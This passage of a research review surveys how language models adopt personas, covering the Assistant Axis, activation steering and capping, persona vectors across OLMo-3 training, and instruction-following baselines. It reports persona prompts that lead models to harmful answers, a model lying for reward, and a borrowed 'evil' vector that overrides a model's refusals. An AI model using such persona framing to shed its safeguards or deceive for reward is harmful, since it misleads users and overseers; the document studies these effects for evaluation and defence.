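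The same approach could work in reverse for Claude Haiku, with a sentence that permits it to stay in character when someone asks about its identity. A large rise in depth would suggest that Claude had been holding back. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) uses a graded series of prompts, from a bare persona, a 20-year-old woman called Jane, to the same persona with an order never to admit to being an AI. A tester could use it to find where in the series each of two checkpoints drops its AI identity. But stronger prompts are also easier to understand, so a change along the series may partly reflect instruction following.

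*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long conversations and found that they gradually returned to their default behaviour. A model that starts in character and slips out of it later probably has a different problem from one that answers as an assistant from the first turn, even if both get the same score for the whole conversation.

Most of Personascope's results rest on eight samples, which gives a simple rate a standard error of up to about 0.18. That is too small to explain the gap between 0.35 and 0.96, but it makes modest differences hard to trust. Berczi and colleagues did not draw new samples to replace refusals, which affects Claude most. Leading questions can also produce the answers they suggest. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on a leading version of one question and 0.00 on an open version, though the overall scores use the open versions. The most important limit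 is that the models come from different companies, so the gap between Claude and Llama can't show what any stage of post-training does.

### Claiming an identity and acting on it

Personascope gives clearer results when the model stays the same and only the way of inducing the character changes. Berczi and colleagues turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort by several methods:

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
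|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a trigger in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also says to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

GPT-4.1 claimed to be Voldemort under all of these methods when asked who it was, but its behaviour varied widely. When someone asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in the prompt refused as an ordinary assistant would, while the version with the full system prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice. Giving the model only the name produced more depth than ordinary fine-tuning but less than half as much drift, so ranking these two methods by identity claims alone would give the wrong order for behaviour.

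A model can also take on a voice completely and still refuse harmful requests. Spiral is a mystical persona that GPT-4o users had encountered, and a short seed text was enough to bring it out. The persona reached a depth of 0.81, yet the model refused all 40 harmful prompts. Refusing a harmful request is therefore poor evidence that a model has refused the character. The two are harder to separate for a villain, because refusing every cruel suggestion is out of character.

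Behaviour can also change for reasons that have little to do with the identity. In the follow-up study, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 with no system prompt lied in 63–69% of trials where a lie would earn a reward. The rate fell to 22% when it was told that it was Claude, to between 20% and 40% under other assistant identities, including GLM's own name, and to 43% with a prompt that contained only the date. Without these comparisons, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* would have attributed to the Claude persona an effect that came mostly from having an assistant prompt of any kind. Studies of a character's influence therefore need a neutral prompt, rather than an empty one, as a baseline.

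Some researchers test whether a model playing a character also treats the character's beliefs as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical characters who would have believed things we now know to be false. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. They then applied a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Fine-tuning on a historical character changed what the models said but hardly changed the probe's readings for the character's false beliefs.

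When someone challenged the model fine-tuned as Darwin about the aether, it withdrew the claim and explained that it was no physicist. It stayed in character, so a test that treats any retreat under pressure as a loss of persona would score it unfairly low. Role-play ability also doesn't require belief. An actor can play Darwin well while knowing that the aether doesn't exist, and we should hold a model to the same standard.

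### A direction from character to assistant

In the second project, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the default assistant character from the other characters the model can play. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from editors and consultants to ghosts and oracles. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then labeled the answers. "Fully role-playing" meant the model took on the role without mentioning it was an AI. "Somewhat role-playing" meant it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's qualities. "No role-playing" covered the rest. The judge's underlying scale, from 0 to 3, is more informative than these labels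 because it separates refusing to answer (0) from declining the role while still helping (1), both of which the labels count as "no role-playing".

For each role with at least ten fully role-playing answers, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over those answers. The result is a list of numbers called a role vector, r. They calculated the same kind of average, m, for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self. With N role vectors, the Assistant Axis is the difference

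a = m − (1/N) Σ rᵢ.

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so this one needs independent support. The researchers also looked for the largest pattern of variation among the role vectors, without using the default assistant to find it. This pattern ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and it was very similar in all three models. The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the reviewer and consultant end, while on the next nine patterns it lay well inside the range. A model's characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

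The axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant, but not which character it has moved towards. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked something harmful. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Similarly, in Personascope, a model could adopt Curie and Voldemort equally deeply, but only Voldemort changed what it was willing to do.

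In long conversations, the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis quite well. Technical questions and requests for instructions kept the model close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own nature moved it away. A comparison of two checkpoints should therefore use the same questions for both, because the effect of different questions could be mistaken for a difference in willingness.

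### Steering with the weights fixed

To test whether the direction affects role-play, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's internal activity h at every position in the text:

h → h + s·a.

A positive s pushes the model towards the assistant and a negative s pushes it away. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so if the model takes on more roles when s is negative, it can't have learned to do so from new training.

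The researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger, and asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" in each role. Unsteered models usually accepted the role but still identified as an AI, which refusal counts miss. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to answer as someone else. In the debugger role, Qwen normally gave its own name and said that it was a language model. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. In the economist role, the steered model said it came from São Paulo.

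Qwen could evidently speak as a human debugger all along, and its ordinary answer reflected a default. The roles are harmless, so caution about dangerous content probably doesn't explain that default. Comparing Qwen with itself gives stronger evidence about willingness than the gap between Claude and Llama does.

Steering along the Assistant Axis is also more convincing than steering towards a specific trait such as cruelty, which may supply the trait itself. The axis averages over a wide range of roles, so it contains little information about debuggers or Brazilian economists, and the model must get those details from the prompt and its own knowledge. However, the direction still contains something that the role-playing answers have in common, and if that is a habit of inventing human biographies, steering will supply the habit directly.

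The judge in this test recorded whose perspective an answer took, not how well the model played the part. Gemma, for instance, seldom answered as a human when steered and more often answered as some kind of named machine. With stronger steering, all three models tended to drift into mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. A model that writes this way when asked to play an accountant has dropped the assistant identity but isn't playing the accountant convincingly. Very strong steering also lowered the quality of the writing, so a role-play score under steering needs a separate coherence score.

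Even moderate steering can change more than the experimenter intends. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested many pairs of behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33–50% of pairs. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. This is especially worrying for role-play, because a judge may well find a longer, more detailed performance more convincing. Comparing answers of similar length would help, as would steering by the same amount in random directions.

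*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction between assistant and role-play, but uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming it is the one true direction. It also uses randomly chosen features of the model to estimate how much movement along the scale occurs only because a feature happens to point partly that way, and subtracts this amount. Testers who compare checkpoints would be wise to treat the Assistant Axis with the same caution, because a direction taken from one checkpoint may fit another less well.

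### Redirecting in place of refusing

Lu and colleagues also steered in the opposite direction, towards the assistant, and tested this on adversarial prompts that give the model a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts. Without the character, they gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the same questions, so they were nearly always able to answer safely.

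Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The model usually still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless, such as lawful protest instead of sabotage. A count of refusals would therefore show almost no change, even though the model had become much less willing to act as the character would. The cause of this change is known, unlike that of the softened villains in Moral RolePlay, because the researchers changed only the model's position on the axis.

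Constant steering also affects conversations that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler method called activation capping. It intervenes only when the model moves too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model is at 7, the min term is 0 and nothing changes. If it has drifted to 2, the min term is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings it back to 5.

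The researchers capped activations at several neighbouring layers in Qwen and Llama. This cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so the method did not work by making the models generally less capable. The true reduction is probably a little smaller, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of measurement.

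None of the four tests measures role-play. A capped model might do just as well at mathematics and much worse at playing a pirate. We expect some loss in role-play because the cap is meant to keep the model near the assistant. In one conversation, capped Qwen was still willing to play a character involved in financial crime, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. A tester would need to run the capped model on benign control personas to find out whether capping affects only harmful behaviour or characters in general.

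### A base model reading the same text

All of these comparisons involve models that can hold a conversation, which a base model often can't. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem with a check that required no writing from the base model. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written in its various roles, and recorded the base model's internal activity as it processed them. They built role vectors from this activity in the same way as before.

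Both versions processed identical text, so differences in writing ability could not affect the comparison. Their main patterns of variation were very similar. The top three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The default assistant's answers again lay at one end of the first pattern. The base model, which had not been trained to be an assistant, apparently already distinguished between characters in much the same way as the post-trained model.

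The vectors for individual roles matched even more closely, with similarities above 0.99. But averages of a model's internal activity tend to have a large part in common whatever the text is about, so even two different roles may produce similar vectors. The three main patterns are more informative because the researchers removed the average over all roles before calculating them.

Recognising a character is easier than writing one, and the base model may be able to do only the first. The check also depends on what the post-trained model was willing to write. If that model played a role too mildly, the base model read a poor example of it, and if it refused the role, the base model read none. The result makes it less likely that post-training created the distinctions between characters, but it doesn't show that the base model could play the characters.

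In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant made the completions describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a spiritual purpose less often. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, with the idea of being an AI added later. However, the base models were finishing sentences about an unnamed speaker and had no assigned role to accept or refuse.

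## Task format and instruction following

Task demands affect assistants as well as base models. An assistant can fail a role-play test because the conversation is long or the request has many parts, so a tester needs to find out how much of a low persona score comes from the task before attributing it to the persona.

### The demand gap

Hu and Frank distinguish a demanding test from a difficult one. In arithmetic, larger numbers make a sum more difficult, which is a fair thing to test. Turning the same sum into a word problem adds a demand, because the model must also read well to calculate it. In role-play, a more complex character makes the task more difficult, while a list of formatting rules adds a demand.

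One of their experiments followed a single base model, OLMo 7B, through ten checkpoints of its training. The model had to complete grids of digits such as this one:

[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]

[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]

[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [ ? ]

The middle digit stays the same along each row, and the first and last digits each rotate through a set of three, so the answer is [8 2 3]. In the demanding version of the task, the model had to write the missing digits. In the other version, the researchers checked whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability among a fixed list of answers. Performance rose earlier in training in the second version, and the effect of the format depended significantly on the amount of training (z = 2.64, p = 0.008).

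Model size had a similar effect. Across 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap between the two formats was larger in smaller models for the digit grids (p = 0.009), for grammar (p = 0.046) and for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). Size had no significant effect on the gap for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and the Pythia models mostly didn't show the pattern.

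Guessing may explain part of the result for the grids. A model that lacks the ability being tested will sometimes rank the right answer first on a list by chance, but it will almost never write the right digits by chance. This raises scores on the easier format, and the effect matters most for weak models. The word-prediction test doesn't have this problem because there is no list to guess from. The researchers compared the probability of the correct word in the passage itself with its probability after a question about which word was likely to come next. The question lowered the probability, especially in smaller models.

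None of these models had post-training, and none had to play a character. Later comparisons of base and post-trained models support the broader point that format can change which model looks better. They don't test whether the gap shrinks with training in role-play, so that remains a plausible extension of the original finding.

### Formats that suit a base model

A tester can lower the demands on a base model by giving it a text to continue instead of an instruction to follow. When Kang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models, they gave the base model the conversation so far as ordinary text and gave the post-trained version the same conversation with an instruction to continue it as the user. Each model wrote eight continuations for every context. The contexts included 1,024 from Reddit, 1,024 from each of two collections of chatbot conversations, and 1,113 from conversations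 in which two people worked on a task such as planning a trip.

The researchers compared the models' remarks with real ones using a score called MAUVE, which groups all the remarks by meaning and compares how often people and the model produce remarks in each group. A model scores lower if it leaves out things people say or writes things they rarely say, and a score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the chatbot conversations, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower.

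MAUVE compares whole collections of remarks, so it doesn't measure whether each remark fits its conversation. If we shuffled a base model's replies among the conversations, the model's score would not change. This matters because base models sometimes write remarks that don't fit the conversation. A high score shows that a base model can produce the range of things people say, but not that it can keep playing one person.

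A second measure looks at the order of a conversation. The researchers labelled what each turn did, such as giving information or making a request, and compared how often different sequences occurred. The divergence from human conversations runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones. The results for sequences of three turns were closer than the MAUVE scores might suggest:

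| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.331 | 0.389 |

The base model was slightly closer to people in one pair, clearly closer in another, and slightly further away in the third. For single turns, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B was much closer to people than its base version, at 0.119 against 0.175. These results are weaker evidence for base models than the MAUVE results.

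Post-trained models failed by expressing too many preferences at once. In one travel-planning conversation, the simulated user had a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing, the real person and the base model both replied that they were well, while the post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained simulators averaged 2.8 to 6.6 expressed preferences per remark, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the post-trained models copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to label.

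The post-trained model did not refuse to play a traveller and clearly understood the list, but it treated background information as instructions to carry out at once. A judge might well find the character unconvincing, though the cause is too much instruction following.

Each pair in this study shares an architecture and initial training, and both versions continue the same conversations, but their prompts differ. The results therefore reflect both post-training and prompt format. Also testing the post-trained models on the bare transcript would help separate these two effects. The speakers are ordinary people whose characters the model has to infer from the conversation, so the study doesn't show how well a base model would follow a written character description.

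Another approach is to teach both versions the format. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to write the user's side of conversations with a chatbot. They used 343,951 real conversations and gave the model a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. To measure success, they calculated perplexity on real users' messages:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

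where N is the number of words or word pieces and P is the probability that the model gave to each piece after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces, so lower is better. These are the results on PRISM, a collection of conversations that the researchers did not use for training:

| Model size | Base, prompted | Post-trained, prompted | Base, then trained as a user |
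|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 53.54 | 20.80 | 10.33 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 40.86 | 36.29 | 7.42 |

With prompting alone, the base models predicted users less well than the post-trained models did. But when the researchers trained both kinds of model as users in the same way, the ones that started from base checkpoints did better. This suggests that the base models were at least as good a foundation, and that part of their early disadvantage came from the task format rather than from a poorer grasp of how users write.

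The extra training keeps the format and data the same across checkpoints, but it also adds skill. The final scores therefore show which checkpoint is easier to train to play a user, not what each could do beforehand. Kang and colleagues succeeded with base models without extra training, which suggests that a better prompt may achieve some of the same effect, although the two studies use different prompts and measures.

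Naous and colleagues also tested whether a model simulating a user could stay in that role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it then answers its own question. Models trained as users kept to their role better than assistants prompted to play users. Playing a person who doesn't know an answer is harmless, so caution probably doesn't explain the assistants' failures. A habit of helping is a more likely cause, and it would lower a persona score for much the same reason as Claude Haiku's habit of answering as an assistant.

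### Matching the wording and the setting

Researchers who look inside models face the same problem, because different prompts can produce different internal activity. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, to find out whether post-training had created it in Llama-3.1-8B or strengthened something already in the base model. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt states a wrong answer.

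The researchers' usual prompt included the user's opinion in the form "I believe the answer is (B)". A base model has not learned that "I" in a prompt means the user, so the same words would not have tested the same thing in both versions. The researchers therefore changed the sentence to "The answer is (B)" for the base model, then retested the post-trained model with the new sentence. They compared the two versions only on questions where each knew the answer but abandoned it under pressure.

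The researchers focused on attention heads, small components that move information from one part of a text to another. They copied a head's output from a run without the wrong opinion into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

recovery = (Δ_copied − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion),

where Δ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one in the model's internal scores. If the lead is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after copying, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

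Some heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion, while heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in the base and post-trained models, as were nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads, so post-training had not created either group from scratch. When the researchers used a head's effect in the base model to predict its effect in the post-trained one, the slope was 1.33 for the opinion heads and 1.01 for the retrieval heads. The opinion heads had therefore become stronger, while the retrieval heads had hardly changed.

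The retrieval heads make this result stronger than a before-and-after comparison of the opinion heads alone. If the new prompt had simply made everything easier for the post-trained model, we would expect the retrieval heads to grow stronger too. However, the post-trained model still received its prompt inside the usual chat markup, while the base model did not. Running the post-trained model on plain text would show whether the markup contributes to the stronger opinion heads.

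The same control would work for role-play. A tester can run a post-trained checkpoint both in its usual chat format and in the format that suits the base model. Research on personality traits in OLMo 3 uses third-person prompts for a similar reason. SimBench, a benchmark of simulated survey answers, instead uses different answer methods for base and post-trained models. This can suit each model better, but any difference between them could also come from the method.

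The format can also matter when both tests use the same post-trained checkpoint. In character training, developers fine-tune a model so that it shows a particular personality without a description in the prompt. One 2026 test used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained in this way on ten personas, including a sarcastic one and a poetic one. In ordinary chat, a classifier identified the personas with scores between 0.86 and 0.94 out of 1, depending on the model. When the same checkpoints wrote emails during longer tasks that involved tools, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

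The models' weights were the same in both tests, so they had not lost their personas. But the drop in scores doesn't show that they became less willing to express those personas. The classifier was trained on chat answers and may be less accurate on emails. A polite work email may also be in character for a sarcastic persona, as it would be for a sarcastic person. If a tester measured one checkpoint in chat and another in a tool-using task, the setting alone could produce a large difference in persona scores.

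### A hundred rounds in character

Once a model can handle the format, a tester can measure its instruction-following baseline, which is how well it follows instructions that involve no persona. *Persistent Personas?* measured this baseline alongside persona fidelity as conversations grew longer. Seven post-trained models played eight characters, including Gaston, Lestat and HAL 9000. Each model also held the same conversations without a persona.

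There were two kinds of conversation, each more than 100 rounds long. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, work and opinions. In the other, a user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon. Continuing each conversation separately for every test question would have been very expensive, so the researchers saved the conversations and cut them at ten evenly spaced points:

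kᵢ = ⌊i·t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

Here t is the length of the conversation, n is the number of cuts, and the brackets mean rounding down. With t = 102 and n = 10, the cuts come after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. The researchers then added each test question to the end of each shortened conversation. The questions stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from the conversation before them.

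The models stayed in character less well as the conversations went on, especially when the user was asking for help. Their answers also became more like the ones they gave with no persona. At the start, a model playing Gaston used words such as "magnificent", while the same model without a persona used phrases such as "as an AI". The researchers counted such patterns for each model and character, and by the last round the number that distinguished the two kinds of answer had fallen by about 41%. This is better evidence of a return to the default than a falling role-play score alone, because incoherent answers would also lower the score but would not resemble the default ones.

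The instruction-following results differed between the interviews and the help conversations. On IFBench, a test of precise requirements such as using four different coordinating conjunctions, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend after the interviews but declined steadily after the help conversations. General answer quality rose towards the no-persona level during the interviews. During the help conversations, it rose at first and then fell, both with and without a persona. The interviews are therefore clearer evidence that a model can lose its character while still following instructions. The loss of character was greater in the help conversations, but a general difficulty with long and varied conversations probably contributed to it.

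IFBench is the more reliable of these two measures. A program checks IFBench answers, while a judge model compared the general answers in pairs. When one of the researchers rated 50 of those pairs, the judge's choices matched the researcher's on 58% of them, hardly better than chance. The judge was also instructed to favour the more in-character answer when two were equally accurate, so the general-answer measure was not fully independent of the persona.

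Models generally followed instructions less well with a persona than without one, and some of this drop may come from playing the character well. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash with no persona answered that she lives in a fictional cartoon world. Playing Juno MacGuff, a sharp-tongued teenager, it replied that it was not a Disney character's personal assistant. That answer is less helpful but more in character. If a later checkpoint answered the question politely as Juno, its instruction-following score would rise because its role-play had become worse. The score without a persona is therefore the best baseline for general ability.

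### The same constraints with and without a role

A more direct comparison uses the same task with and without a role. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which a user had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They wrote a second version of each request without the role and added the same one to three constraints to both versions, such as banning commas, requiring exactly eight sentences or fixing the closing phrase. A program checked the answers and passed only those that met every constraint. They tested eight models on about 1,340 pairs of requests each.

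All eight models did worse with a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Adjusting for answer length hardly changed the result, even though a model in an expert role tends to write more and so has more chances to break a rule. The odds ratio was 0.124 before the adjustment and 0.127 after it, where 1 would mean that the role had no effect. The drops were largest for constraints on the body of the text, such as forbidden words and length, and smaller for constraints on its outer form, such as having a title.

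In most models, adding the role also produced more expert content. One task was to describe a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, in exactly eight sentences. Without a role, the model described a generic method for making predictions from data. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", it covered problems specific to these patients, such as the danger of giving too much fluid to someone with a brain injury. Ji and colleagues argue that a role pushes a model towards detailed, specific writing, which makes the constraints harder to meet. This is more plausible than a role making the model unable to count sentences, although they didn't test the explanation directly.

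The researchers also scored how well each answer reflected the assigned role's perspective and experience, on a scale from 0 to 100. Judge and human ratings agreed closely on this measure. Setting these scores beside the instruction-following results shows why a tester needs both:

| Model | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, with role | Role embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 76.3 |
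| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 70.2 |

Gemini and Llama followed plain instructions almost equally well, but Llama was far worse at taking on a role. The small Qwen model met fewer constraints than Llama but embodied its roles much better. The correlation between plain instruction following and role embodiment is about −0.28 across all eight models, and about 0.71 without Llama. With so few models, one unusual case can reverse the correlation, so we can't use this study to predict how well a model will embody a role from how well it follows instructions.

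### Reading the two scores together

The two scores can combine in four ways:

| Persona fidelity | Plain instruction following | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The model can play this persona and does so. |
| Good | Poor | The role-play format suits the model better than the instruction test does. |
| Poor | Good | The problem lies with the persona, the model's knowledge of it, or its place in the prompt. |
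| Poor | Poor | The model may not be able to handle the task, so the persona score says little. |

When both scores are good, there is no failure to explain, though the result applies only to the personas tested. A model that plays teachers and doctors well may still play a villain too mildly.

A base model can easily combine good persona fidelity with poor instruction following. It may convincingly continue a character's speech when the prompt is a page of dialogue, but when the prompt is a list of constraints, it may write more constraints instead of following them. A tester should not lower such a model's persona score for poor instruction following, because the role-play test did not depend on that skill.

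When both scores are poor, the next step is to try a simpler format, such as turning the character description into the opening of a scene or asking the model to choose between two replies. If fidelity improves, the model has some ability that didn't show in the original format. If it doesn't, the model may lack the skill or the knowledge, or the new format may still be too demanding.

Poor fidelity is most relevant to willingness when the model follows instructions well, because it can understand and carry out requests but doesn't carry out this one. If its answers also resemble those it gives with no persona, a tendency to return to the default assistant character is a reasonable explanation. That explanation is stronger if a later checkpoint behaves this way and an earlier one with similar instruction following did not.

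Even so, the Llama 3.3 results show why this combination doesn't prove unwillingness. The roles in that study were mostly professional, and playing a cardiologist well requires some medical knowledge. Without any role, Llama scored only 1.99 out of 5 for the expert depth of its answers, compared with 3.24 for the largest Qwen model and 3.45 for GPT-5.4. It may have embodied its roles poorly because it had less expertise, which a test that bans commas would not detect.

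In long conversations, a model may also lose its persona because the description is so far back. *Persistent Personas?* put the persona description at the very beginning and each IFBench requirement in the final message. A model could therefore follow the requirement and lose the persona only because the requirement was recent and the description was 100 rounds old. The paper suggests that the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence. Larger models also lost less of their character, which fits a limit on ability at least as well as a disposition.

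A fairer baseline would put an ordinary instruction in the same place as the persona. The tester could tell the model at the start to end every answer with a question, and check whether it still does so after 100 rounds. If this habit fades as quickly as the persona, the likely cause is the length of the conversation. If the habit lasts while the persona fades, the cause probably has more to do with the persona itself. As a second check, the tester could repeat the character description just before the final question. A model that had merely lost track of the description should then return to character.

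## Persona traits traced through the training of OLMo-3

Because prompts strongly affect role-play scores, some researchers look for traits in the model's internal activity instead. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They tracked four traits ("evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous") through 17 checkpoints of pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and then through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

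### Extracting a direction for a trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, much as the Assistant Axis corresponds to the default assistant character. Researchers first extracted such vectors from post-trained models, which can follow an instruction to be evil. Base models often can't, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote each instruction as a third-person description of a man called Alex. For the evil trait, one description says Alex wants to cause harm and enjoys other people's pain, while its opposite says he has strong ethics and likes to help.

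The researchers rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences for the model to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and 20 unfinished sentences, which made 100 combinations. The researchers kept only the continuations that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored above 50 out of 100 for both the intended character and coherence.

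Next, they averaged the model's internal activity over the continuations that passed. If h̄⁺ is the average for the evil Alex and h̄⁻ the average for the good one, the persona vector is

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as being about Alex and a wallet. To test the vector, the researchers added it to the model's activity h while the model continued new sentences with no description of Alex's character:

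h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. μ is the average length of the activation vectors in the model being steered, and c sets the strength of the push relative to μ. If the average length is 40 in one checkpoint and 100 in another, a c of 0.5 gives pushes of 20 and 50. The push is scaled this way because the average length changes a lot during pretraining, and a push of fixed size could overwhelm one checkpoint and barely affect another.

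The steering effect is the change in the judge's trait score T:

Δ = T(steered) − T(unsteered).

The researchers measured it on 20 neutral sentences, with ten continuations of each. As controls, they also steered with random directions and with vectors made after shuffling the labels on the good and evil continuations. The controls' effects were near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the results.

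The formula for Δ does not account for coherence, although the extraction step does. One steered continuation, which turned a sentence about influencing people into a story about a shooting, scored 90.9 for evil but only 18.8 for coherence. Human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a text that the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the judge can identify clear cases of a trait, but only weak evidence that a difference of a few points is meaningful.

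### Incoherent text and missing traits

At some early checkpoints, the researchers could not extract a vector. Their tables mark these cases "incoherent" if the continuations failed the coherence filter, and "no persona" if the continuations were coherent but didn't express the trait.

| Tokens of training | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent |
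| 8.4 billion | no persona | incoherent | incoherent | no persona |
| 12.6 billion | +9.69 | +12.14 | +16.94 | no persona |
| 21.0 billion | +8.69 | +8.82 | +13.56 | +1.15 |

A single success rate would be zero whether the model wrote incoherent text or coherent text without the trait. We learn almost nothing about the trait from incoherent text, but coherent text without it is some evidence that the model can't yet express the trait from this description. The model may instead have failed to connect the description with the sentence it was continuing.

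Each mark applies to one trait at one checkpoint. At 8.4 billion tokens, the model wrote coherently enough about an evil Alex but not about a sycophantic one. Marks can also reverse, as with humour, which had a usable vector at 21.0 and 29.4 billion tokens but was marked "no persona" at 37.7 billion. When very few continuations pass the filter, some of these results are probably due to chance.

In a post-trained model, extraction can also fail because the model refuses. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model refused to write examples whenever the instructions contained the word "evil", so there was nothing to average. They then took a vector from a fine-tuned version that did write such examples and added it to the original. The original's evil score rose to as much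 as 62 out of 100, but scores varied very widely between answers.

The failed extraction therefore reflected refusal more than an inability to produce evil text. This evidence is incomplete, because the borrowed vector may have carried something that the other version learned during its extra training. The researchers also call a trait "intractable" both when the model refuses to write examples and when it shows no measurable trait, but a comparison of checkpoints needs to distinguish these two failures.

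### How early the directions appear

Vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness all worked by 12.6 billion tokens, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe as within 0.22% of pretraining. The humour vector developed much more slowly and added only 5.25 points at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that malice is common online and easy to express, whereas humour requires a better grasp of how people use language.

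The study also recorded a pass rate, the share of continuations from the trait description that scored at least 50 for the trait. The pass rate generally rose during pretraining, but steering did not consistently get stronger with it. The evil vector from 29.4 billion tokens raised its own checkpoint's score by 20.37 points, while the vector from the end of pretraining raised its checkpoint's score by 16.47 points.

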